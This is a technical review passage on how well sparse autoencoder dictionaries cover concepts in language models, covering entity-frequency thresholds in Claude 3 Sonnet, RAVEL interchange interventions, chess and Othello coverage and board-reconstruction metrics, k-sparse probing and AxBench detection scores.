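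They speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary with $N$ live latents had one for each of the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of these would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. That would explain why the threshold falls as the dictionary grows, but not why the constant of proportionality is close to 1.

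When a rare element lacks a latent, it is also unclear whether this is because the element was rare in the dictionary's training text or because Sonnet itself represents it less distinctly. The two explanations are hard to separate because the dictionaries' training text was very similar to Sonnet's own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives some support to the first, since it found that dictionaries trained on artificial data recovered almost only the most frequent features, even though the rare ones were certainly present.

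If the dictionary's training is responsible, a different training method might move the threshold. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, point out that ordinary gradient descent learns a latent's direction more slowly when the latent activates infrequently. They prove that a particular rescaling of the updates gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. They built a dictionary called BeFOND on this idea, and it detected rare features in artificial data with few misses or false alarms. Testing whether it would also find more of the rare elements and cities would take a search like the one on Sonnet.

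### Possible errors in the search

The frequency counts are rough. Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side, and they note that this gives false positives for "lead", which is usually a verb or an ordinary noun in English text, so the metal looks far more common than it is. The search also misses any mention followed by a comma or full stop, which makes every concept look rarer. If half of all mentions come before punctuation, the true frequencies are twice the measured ones, and the 50% point moves from just under $1/N$ to just under $2/N$.

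$N$ has a similar problem. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. If a latent fires only on a concept mentioned once every 12 million tokens, and the mentions are independent, it has about a 43% chance of not firing in such a sample. Some of the largest dictionary's "dead" latents may therefore just be very specific, though this is less likely because real latents often fire on several tokens around a mention. The general pattern still holds, but the agreement with $1/N$ is best read as accurate to an order of magnitude.

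The search also checks only the five latents that fire most strongly. Up to 300 latents fire on an average token in these dictionaries, so these five may be only about 2% of the active ones. In the Feynman prompt, latents for physicists, surnames or the name Richard could all fire more strongly than one for Feynman himself. If his latent ranked sixth, the search would wrongly record that he had none.

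A search that uses one prompt per entity can also miss latents. A borough's latent might fire reliably in articles about local elections but not when the name appears in a bare phrase. Using several kinds of prompt would catch more of these cases, but someone would have to read more explanations.

These two problems make coverage look too low. The generated explanations can make it look too high or too low, since they may be too vague or may fit only the strongest firings. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues examined in detail fires most strongly on the bridge but also fires weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The search has no negative examples and only one positive example per concept, so it can measure neither precision nor recall.

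Finally, several latents can jointly represent a concept. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Together these specify New York City, but neither latent's explanation names it, so the search would count the city as missing.

It's hard to say how far these errors offset one another in the 60% figure. The comparison between dictionaries is more reliable, because all three were searched in the same way and the differences between them are large.

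### RAVEL: changing one fact about an entity

Named entities can also help test whether a dictionary separates the facts a model has learned about them. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least 500 entities of each type. Each of the 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

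The test is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the model's activation on one input with the corresponding part from another input. For a sparse dictionary and the attribute "continent", it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and encode the activation on "Paris" into latents.
2. Run it on "Tokyo is a large city" and encode the activation on "Tokyo".
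3. Give the latents chosen for "continent" their Tokyo values and leave the other latents at their Paris values.
4. Decode the result, put it back into the model on the Paris prompt, and read the answer, which should now be "Asia".
5. Make the same change on the prompt "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

The Cause score for an attribute $A$ is the share of prompts about $A$ on which the answer changes to the second entity's value. The Iso score (for isolation) is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

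$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\right]$$

An intervention that changes nothing gets a Disentangle score of about 0.5, so any result has to be compared with that baseline. Its Iso is about 1 because researchers generally keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, and its Cause is about 0 as long as the two entities differ in the attribute.

The first result for SAEs was poor by that standard. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations from Llama2-7B and used a linear classifier to choose the latents for each attribute. The SAEs scored 0.486 on entities held out from training and 0.468 on held-out prompt templates. Replacing the whole activation scored about 0.40. The best method, which uses labels to learn a set of directions for each attribute, scored 0.601 and 0.656. Reconstruction error may explain part of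 the SAEs' low scores, since every intervention on latents also replaces the activation with an imperfect copy.

Some failures probably come from the model rather than the dictionary. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried, as were latitude and longitude, although language and continent could be separated. For the country attribute, the best method's isolation also rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a dictionary might do badly only because it was trained on an early layer.

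RAVEL does not count how many entities have latents. A dictionary could score well with latents for countries and languages but none for any individual city. The chosen set can also contain many latents, so a good score does not mean that there is a single latent for "country". The 2025 and 2026 results below all come from RAVEL or a subset of it, so they neither repeat nor update the London borough count.

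### Recent RAVEL scores

Most recent scores use the version in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues restricted the test to cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, and kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates that the model handled best. They replaced the linear classifier with a trained mask that picks the latents to swap. Half of the 7,000 training examples rewarded changing the target attribute, and half rewarded preserving the others. A supervised method scored 0.87, which serves as a practical ceiling. Scores generally rose with L0. Among dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka designs did best in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200.

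In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test five times on one public dictionary of that width for Gemma-2-2B. The combined score averaged 0.706, a little over halfway from doing nothing to the supervised ceiling. Its standard deviation between runs was 0.001, compared with 0.019 for the Cause score alone. For the combined score to be so stable, Cause and Iso must move in opposite directions from run to run, presumably because the trained mask trades one for the other. The combined score is therefore better for comparing two dictionaries on a single run each. Chanin puts its smallest reliable difference at 0.004, compared with 0.075 for Cause.

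A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to what the dictionary has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more, while dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed frozen at random values scored 0.57 to 0.62. Dictionaries whose directions could move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points, reached 0.78. This last result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's direction. The fully frozen dictionaries are a cleaner comparison. They score clearly lower than trained ones but higher than doing nothing, so some of a typical RAVEL score comes from having many latents and a mask trained with labels.

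The mask may also explain why some improvements to dictionaries leave RAVEL scores unchanged. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that reduces feature splitting and absorption (a general latent failing to activate where a more specific one does instead). BatchTopK dictionaries trained with this penalty scored about the same on RAVEL as ordinary ones. If "country" is split among several latents, the mask can select all of them.

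Vafaii and colleagues report that BeFOND scored higher on RAVEL than every dictionary they compared it with, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its score also kept improving as they widened it from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the others largely levelled off. So the plateau in ordinary dictionaries comes at least partly from how researchers train them, rather than from a limit set by the model.

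All of these comparisons are between dictionaries. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, compares public SAEs with other ways of dividing up an activation, using RAVEL's cities and three of their attributes. Half of the test prompts call for a changed answer and half for an unchanged one, so doing nothing again scores about 50%. These are the percentages of correct answers at each method's best layer:

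| What the intervention swaps | Gemma-2: continent | country | language | Llama-3.1: continent | country | language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with labels | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected entries of the raw activation | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| The whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE latents were one point ahead of raw entries in two of the six columns and behind in the other four. Averaged over layers, they were behind in all six. The most striking case was the country of a city in Gemma-2, where raw entries reached 65%, so the information was partly separable. Selecting SAE latents gave 56%, slightly less than swapping the whole activation.

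## Chess and Othello models, where the list can be written from the rules

Board games let researchers measure precision and recall for every concept on a list, which was not possible in the search for cities and elements in Claude 3 Sonnet. A short program can replay a game and determine what is on every square after every move, so a concept such as "there is a white knight on f3" has an exact label at every position.

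Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used lists of concepts written from the games' rules to define two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. They applied them to two small language models, each with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. ChessGPT was trained on 16 million human games in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which it processes one character at a time. OthelloGPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither model is given the board, but ChessGPT predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without tracking the position.

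### The list of concepts

The main list has one concept for each kind of piece on each square. Chess has 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece (six in each colour), so its list has 64 × 12 = 768 concepts. Othello also has 64 squares but only black and white discs, so its list has 64 × 2 = 128.

Earlier probing work found that both models represent pieces as "mine" or "my opponent's" rather than as white or black. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took activations only from the token just before White's move, where "mine" always means White.

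The reconstruction score also leaves out chess pieces that are still on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a dictionary can get much of the board right just by tracking how far into the text it is. A dictionary trained on the first layer, where probes find very little board information, scored 0.52 with the starting squares included and 0.01 without them. The linear probe's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when both starting squares and blank ones were excluded.

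### Coverage and the threshold sweep

Each latent $j$ becomes a yes-or-no classifier that fires when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it reaches in the data:

$$\phi_{j,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ z_j(x) > t \cdot z_j^{\max}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Coverage is then the general formula from the first section, with F1 as the match score and a choice of threshold as well as latent:

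$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_t \max_j\, F_1(\phi_{j,t};\, c)$$

The sweep covers $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$, and the best value is usually 0.2 or less. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post by Karvonen, follows latent 172 through the sweep. When the latent is active at all, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. The chance of the knight rises to 100% when the latent is above 20% of its maximum activation, and the chance of the bishop rises to 98% when it is above half. The latent seems to represent a familiar arrangement of pieces, possibly from a particular opening.

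The coverage score can depend on whether each concept has its own threshold. Suppose the best F1 scores for two concepts are 0.9 and 0.3 at $t = 0$, and 0.5 and 0.8 at $t = 0.2$. Coverage is 0.85 with separate thresholds, but 0.65 with the better shared threshold. The formula above, as printed in the 2024 paper, allows separate thresholds, but the accompanying text describes picking the best coverage score from the sweep, which sounds like a shared one. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reuses the metric and defines it with a shared threshold.

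### Board reconstruction

Latent 172 would do badly on coverage if the knight often stands on f3 in other arrangements, because it would miss all of those. But it's still very informative when it fires. Board reconstruction gives credit for this kind of latent:

1. On one set of games, find every concept that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. Recall doesn't matter, and a latent can have several such concepts.
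2. On new games, predict that a concept is present if any of its latents fires.
3. Compute the F1 of the whole predicted board against the real one, and average over positions.

Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 400 positions, and four latents each fire on a different 100 of them and nowhere else. One might fire only when there is also a pawn on e4, another only when there is also a bishop on c4. Each latent has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. Together they fire on all 400 positions with no false positives. If latents split every concept on the list this way, coverage is 0.40 and board reconstruction is 1.0.

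Under this rule, adding more high-precision latents doesn't always help, because latents can share correct predictions but make different errors. If ten latents all fire on the same 95 correct positions, and each also fires on five wrong positions that none of the others fire on, each has a precision of 0.95. Combined, they give 95 correct predictions and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.66.

Reconstruction can also be lower than coverage. For "the player to move can give check", the best single latent in ChessGPT had an F1 of 0.54, but reconstruction was 0.27 because few latents predicted the concept with precision above 0.95.

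### Results for pieces and discs

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on activations after the sixth layer, with widths of 4,096 and 8,192. Half of their four training methods used p-annealing, which starts with the usual L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of active latents. For comparison, they trained SAEs on copies of the two models with random weights. These are the best scores:

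| Score | Linear probe | SAE on the trained network | SAE on a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

(An appendix gives lower chess scores for the trained network, 0.41 and 0.67, and doesn't explain the difference.)

Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring code for Othello coverage masks the 64 "blank square" concepts but still divides by all 192, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. They leave their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the 2024 scores. If the 0.52 has the same ceiling, the average best F1 over the other 128 concepts was about 0.78. The probe's 0.99 clearly isn't subject to this ceiling, so the table makes the gap look much larger than it is.

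The same correction raises the random network's coverage from 0.27 to about 0.4. An Othello board fills up steadily, so a given player holds a given square in roughly a quarter of positions. A latent that fired on every position would therefore get an F1 of about 0.4 for such a concept. The random network's coverage may reflect little more than how common the concepts are, and its reconstruction score of 0.08 is consistent with this.

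Chess could have a similar ceiling. No pawn can stand on the first or last rank, and a white pawn on the second rank or a black one on the seventh is always on its starting square. So 48 of the 768 concepts never have a positive example. If they count as zeros, coverage can't exceed 0.94.

### What the gap to the probe means

The probe's scores show that nearly the whole board is linearly readable from the activations, so coverage isn't low because the model lacks the information. Rarity probably doesn't explain the low coverage of common placements either. Under the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the threshold for a dictionary with 4,096 live latents is about one in 4,000, and a knight on f3 is far more common than that.

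Most of the gap in the chess scores seems to come from concepts being spread over several latents, since combining latents raises the score from 0.48 to 0.85. Karvonen and colleagues interpret the remaining distance to the probe as a sign that SAEs don't capture everything in the activations. That is plausible, but their rule also discards information. It excludes even a latent with a precision of 0.94, and it doesn't use the fact that a latent is inactive. Training a linear probe on all the latents together would help to show how much of the remaining gap is due to the dictionary and how much to the rule.

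A perfect dictionary also might not score 1.0 on coverage. Karvonen's post mentions studies of chess experts, who remember realistic positions very well but not randomly placed pieces, which suggests that they store meaningful patterns rather than individual squares. If ChessGPT does the same, a faithful dictionary would have latents for patterns, and its coverage of single squares would be well below 1. The post also describes an earlier search in OthelloGPT for single latents with both high precision and high recall, which found one for only 33 of 192 square states.

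### Differences that the usual metrics missed

Karvonen and colleagues expected the dictionaries with 8,192 latents to be better than those with 4,096. The two widths did equally well on the usual metrics, L0 and how much of the model's performance the dictionary's reconstruction preserves, but the wider dictionaries did better on coverage and board reconstruction. Some of the rise in coverage could come from picking the best of twice as many latents. But lucky selection doesn't explain all of the improvement, because board reconstruction also rose, and its latents are chosen on one set of games and scored on another.

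Dictionaries trained with p-annealing also scored higher than Gated ones on the new metrics, although the two were about equal on the usual metrics. The new metrics are still consistent with the usual ones, since both new scores were highest for dictionaries with a good balance between sparsity and reconstruction.

The board-game metrics don't distinguish every pair of SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports no significant difference on them between Matryoshka and other SAEs, apart from some decline at high L0.

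### Strategy concepts and random networks

For chess, Karvonen and colleagues added a second list of concepts that matter for strategy or for finding legal moves. They chose them by hand, drawing on earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. OthelloGPT learned from random play, so it has no such list. The table gives F1 scores for some of these concepts:

| Concept | Trained: probe | Trained: best latent | Random: probe | Random: best latent |
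|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Player can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The latent for en passant (a rare pawn capture that is legal for one move only) is impressive because nothing similar appears on the random network. The queen latent is less so, since a latent on a random network does almost as well. Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so the position in the text is a good clue. The same clue helps with castling rights, and castling also has its own notation, which makes the answer easy to read from the text. "Can give check" gains only 0.02 from training,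 and its score on the random network is what a latent that always fires would get for a concept true in 35% of positions.

Forks and pins are hard to interpret for a different reason. The probe itself does badly on them, so ChessGPT may not represent them linearly, or at all. The full table also includes pieces on squares, and six of its 15 entries have a probe score below 0.95. Averaging all the strategy concepts into one coverage figure mixes these cases together.

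### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Comparison with the random network doesn't reveal every shortcut. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+", so a latent could get a perfect score for check by detecting the sign. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg tested this on 30 latents that had scored as perfect classifiers of check on the 2024 metrics. When they deleted the plus sign from the text and left the moves unchanged, the latents almost never fired.

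ChessGPT still knew something about the check. It can predict the plus sign itself about 97% of the time, and without the sign it made a legal move about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% when the sign was there. Kutasov and Steinberg expected a model that ignored the check to do worse than 60%. So the model seems to have a second source of information that these latents don't capture. (The project took five days, and they warn of possible bugs.)

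Several of the latents were more specific than the label, such as one for checks by a knight. Setting all 30 to 30% of their maximum made ChessGPT favour king moves, whether or not the player was in check. As a group, the latents would therefore have passed a causal test, even though they depend on the plus sign. Comparison with the random network did not reveal this dependence because that network has not learned to carry the sign forward to the token where the test takes its activations.

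### Later uses of the metrics

The metrics work on any set of units, including a model's own neurons. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) applied them to chess models without a dictionary. Its model, MoE-X, splits each feed-forward layer into eight parallel "experts" and runs two of them on each token, favouring those with the fewest active neurons. MoE-X's neurons scored 0.428 on coverage and 0.840 on reconstruction, compared with 0.356 and 0.608 for an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters.

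Making an ordinary model's feed-forward layers four times wider raised coverage to 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE on the narrower model at a similar total parameter count. High coverage is therefore possible without a dictionary, and a dictionary's score is more informative when compared with that of the model's own neurons.

Yang and colleagues also found that the two metrics did not always change together. Replacing the activation function in the experts with ReLU, under ordinary routing, raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but left coverage almost unchanged (0.424 and 0.418). They also measured reconstruction in every layer of an ordinary model, and it peaked at layer 6. That supports the layer chosen in 2024, but it also means that a dictionary could score lower because it was trained on a different layer.

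Cao and colleagues used the metrics to help choose dictionaries for detecting illegal moves in OthelloGPT. They scored a grid of 516 dictionaries trained on layer 5 and picked one from each of eight designs, all with similar sparsity (an L0 between 184 and 260). Their version of the reconstruction metric also counts a latent's precision only if the latent fires on at least ten positions, which helps exclude latents that appear precise only because they rarely fire. Despite their similar sparsity, the eight dictionaries had reconstruction scores ranging from 0.464 to 0.938.

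## Reading a labelled concept from one or a few latents

A program can work out every concept on a chessboard from the rules of chess, but ordinary text has no equivalent rules. Tests on general language models therefore mostly use text that people have already labelled, such as biographies labelled by profession. The usual method is k-sparse probing, in which a classifier predicts the label from only $k$ latents. Gurnee and colleagues introduced sparse probing in 2023 to find individual neurons, and others then applied it to dictionaries.

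### How k-sparse probing works

For a concept such as "this biography is about a nurse", the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on labelled texts and encode its activations into latents. To get one number per latent for each text, either average the latent over the tokens or take its value on the last token.
2. Compare each latent's average on texts with the concept and on texts without it, and keep the $k$ latents that differ most.
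3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from those $k$ latents.
4. Measure its accuracy or AUROC on texts that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, write the score in step 2 as

$$\Delta_j = \left|\, \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} z_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} z_j(x) \,\right|$$

where $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with and without the concept. An L1 penalty is another way to choose latents. It adds $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ to the classifier's loss, which pushes the weights of unhelpful latents to exactly zero. Kantamneni and colleagues use both, so their classifier can end up with fewer than $k$ latents.

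The mean difference is quick to compute, but it favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent fires at strength 1 on every text with the concept and never on the others, while a second averages 12 on texts with the concept and 10 on the rest. The first is a perfect detector, but its mean difference is 1 and the second's is 2, so a test with $k=1$ would choose the second.

A high score at $k=1$ means that a single latent separates the labelled texts when its threshold is fitted to the labels. This is an activation match. A score that is low at $k=1$ and rises with $k$ is harder to interpret. The concept may be divided among several latents, as in the example of four latents that each catch a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3. But several latents that merely correlate with the concept can produce the same rise. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent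 for technical terms in computing and engineering had an AUROC of 0.92 on the task of detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room".

A probe on the full activations helps to interpret the other scores. These are made-up AUROC values:

| $k=1$ | $k=5$ | Full activations | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | One latent captures the concept |
| 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 | A few latents share the concept, or a few correlates add up |
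| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.97 | The model has the concept, but no small group of latents does |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 | The model may not represent the concept linearly, so the dictionary may not be at fault |

Kantamneni and colleagues plotted scores for values of $k$ from 1 to 512 on 113 datasets. Nearly all the curves rose steadily. A few jumped at a particular $k$, which suggests that the newly added latents encoded much of the information about the concept and that ranking by mean difference had placed them too low.

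Preserving more information in a dictionary does not necessarily concentrate it in fewer latents. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, added a training term that rewards reconstructions from which linear probes make the same predictions as from the original activations. On GPT-2 small this reduced the disagreement between the two sets of predictions by about 11% without hurting reconstruction. In a matched pair of dictionaries for a Pythia model, however, probes limited to a few latents did no better with the new term. (That is only one pair.)

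### From OpenAI's probe loss to 113 datasets

Gao and colleagues used an early version of this test in 2024, on their 61 classification datasets. They skipped the mean difference. For each dataset they fitted a one-variable logistic regression to every latent in turn and recorded the lowest loss:

$$\min_{j,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(w z_j + b) - (1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(w z_j + b)\right)\right]$$

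Here $y$ is the label (0 or 1) and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Guessing on balanced classes gives a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction gives 0. Checking every latent avoids the problem with large activations. But $z_j$ is the value before the TopK step sets most latents to zero, so a latent could score well for a concept even if it never fires on it. So the probe loss measures whether the encoder has a direction for the concept.

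The loss generally fell as dictionaries got wider and as training on GPT-4's activations progressed, although the training used no labels. TopK dictionaries mostly beat ReLU ones, and both clearly beat the raw entries of the activation. Allowing more active latents lowered the loss at first and then raised it. As with the chess dictionaries, some of the gain from width may be due to chance, because a wider dictionary has more latents to select from. Gao and colleagues called the metric "quite noisy" and thought that more and better tasks would help.

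The version in SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five sources: professions in biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the languages of European Parliament proceedings, programming languages on GitHub, and topics of news articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut off at 128 tokens. The test averages each latent's activation over the tokens and reports accuracy for $k$ = 1, 2 and 5. It skips the first 150 characters of GitHub files to keep licence notices from revealing the programming language.

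All the dictionaries scored much higher than a probe on the same number of raw activation entries, which reached 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. But their scores fell within a narrow range, so the test barely distinguished between designs, widths or sparsities. The best results at $k=1$ came from wide ReLU dictionaries with an L0 above 200, although other designs beat ReLU on five of the eight SAEBench metrics.

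Results on the small model Pythia-160M followed a different pattern. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that it represents concepts such as professions more weakly. If so, a low score there may reflect the model more than the dictionary. Gupte and colleagues used the 35 tasks in November 2026 to compare single-latent and all-latent probes.

The newer version, *sae probes*, packages the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues so that they work with any dictionary that loads in the SAELens software library. SAEBench later added it as a second probing test. It sets the strength of the L1 penalty by cross-validation, which means trying several strengths and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out parts of the training data. Chanin ran both versions on the same dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents:

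| Test | Accuracy at $k=1$ | Accuracy at $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's original 35 tasks | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| *sae-probes*, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 |

Going from one latent to five adds 0.13 on the first list and less than 0.04 on the second. So a dictionary can look as if it spreads concepts out on one list and concentrates them on another. (The newer test was also steadier at $k=1$, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between repeated runs, compared with 0.009.)

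### Latents against ordinary logistic regression

Kantamneni and colleagues built their collection of datasets to test whether classifiers work better with latents than with raw activations. If latents correspond to concepts, using them should help, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. The datasets range from the sport an athlete plays to whether one sentence logically follows from another. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and public dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

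Kantamneni and colleagues first used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, all trained on raw activations. They then repeated the selection after adding SAE probes with $k$ = 16 and $k$ = 128, and compared the test scores from the two selections. Choosing on validation data prevents SAE probes from getting credit for a lucky test result. For noisy labels and changed distributions, where validation data would be misleading, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

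| Setting | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | The practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of 113 datasets, and average AUROC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of the data | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression did better on average |
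| Changed distribution | Eight datasets with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Logistic regression usually did better |

The first four results also held on Llama-3.1-8B. With two examples of each class and 131,000 latents to search, many latents will separate the four texts by accident. This makes it hard for a classifier to find a good latent when data is scarce, which is when one might expect such a latent to help most. Several methods reached perfect validation scores with very little data, so the practitioner had no real basis for choosing among them.

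These results are weaker evidence about coverage than they may seem. If logistic regression reaches an AUROC of 0.98 and the best latent reaches 0.95, the dictionary still has a good match for the concept. The main comparisons also used 16 or 128 latents, so they do not test whether a concept has its own latent.

Dictionary width made almost no difference, whereas a higher L0 helped. In the search on Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The results probably differ because most of the 113 concepts are common enough for the narrowest dictionary to have learned whatever a wider one would, so this list probably can't show the benefit of additional width.

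Using only the last token may also miss some matches, because a latent that fires in the middle of a text can be inactive at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using last-token activations beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure dropped to 8.7% when the baseline could also use all tokens, combined with a learned weighting.

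### What the best latents respond to

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the best single latent for each dataset. They took the 128 latents with the largest mean differences in a dictionary of about 131,000, tested each one alone, and had GPT-4o describe the winner. Some of the winners are what one would hope for, and others are not:

| Concept | AUROC | Description of the best latent |
|---|---|---|
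| The text contains "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, especially living rooms |
| The athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams and players |
| The place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| The historical figure is male | 0.892 | References to women |
| The headline dates from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| The article is on a given news topic (three tasks) | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |

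The Italy latent does respond to Italian places, so its description is wrong, and searching the descriptions would have missed the concept. The latent for women matches "male" because the score ignores the direction of the difference. That match should count as coverage unless the list requires a latent that fires on men.

The news row is the most worrying one for a coverage test. The same latent scores about 0.99 on all three topics, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it was detecting text length. It could not score this high on all three if each topic's negative examples were articles on the other topics, so the positive and negative examples must differ in something besides topic. With a cut-off of 0.95, a coverage test would count all three topics as covered because of one irrelevant latent. Similarly, a latent that fires on punctuation scored 0.82 at distinguishing AI-written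 from human-written text, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop.

A latent that does match a labelled concept can still be narrower than the label. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the "living room" texts into French, the AUROC of the best latent fell from 0.99 to 0.64. When they then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The latent covers the English phrase, but a test that uses only English text can't distinguish this from covering the concept.

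Wrong labels can also make a good latent look poor. One latent in the widest dictionary seems to fire on ungrammatical sentences, and it scored 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled by grammaticality. Many of its apparent errors were sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of a sample of the labels. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a 128-latent probe or logistic regression did.

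Logistic regression on raw activations could expose the same faults in both datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* adds that the faults were considerably easier to find with latents, because tools for browsing latents already exist.

### AxBench: concepts taken from the dictionary's own labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on a longer and more specific list. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, hosts automatically written descriptions of the latents in Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and used each one as a concept.

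For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that include it. The ordinary negative examples were the tested Gemma model's replies to unrelated instructions. The evaluation set also had harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. If the concept were river banks, for example, a harder negative could be a text about a bank that lends money. Each concept had 144 training texts and about 72 evaluation texts.

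Wu and colleagues chose the latent for each concept in two ways. The first was to use the latent whose description had supplied the concept. The second was to compute every latent's AUROC on the training texts and take the highest. These are the average AUROCs on the evaluation texts, along with those of some other methods:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
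| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model whether the concept is present | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen by training AUROC | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Every concept on this list is some latent's description, so coverage by explanation match is 100%. But these latents detected the concepts in their descriptions rather poorly. Wu and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to be about individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

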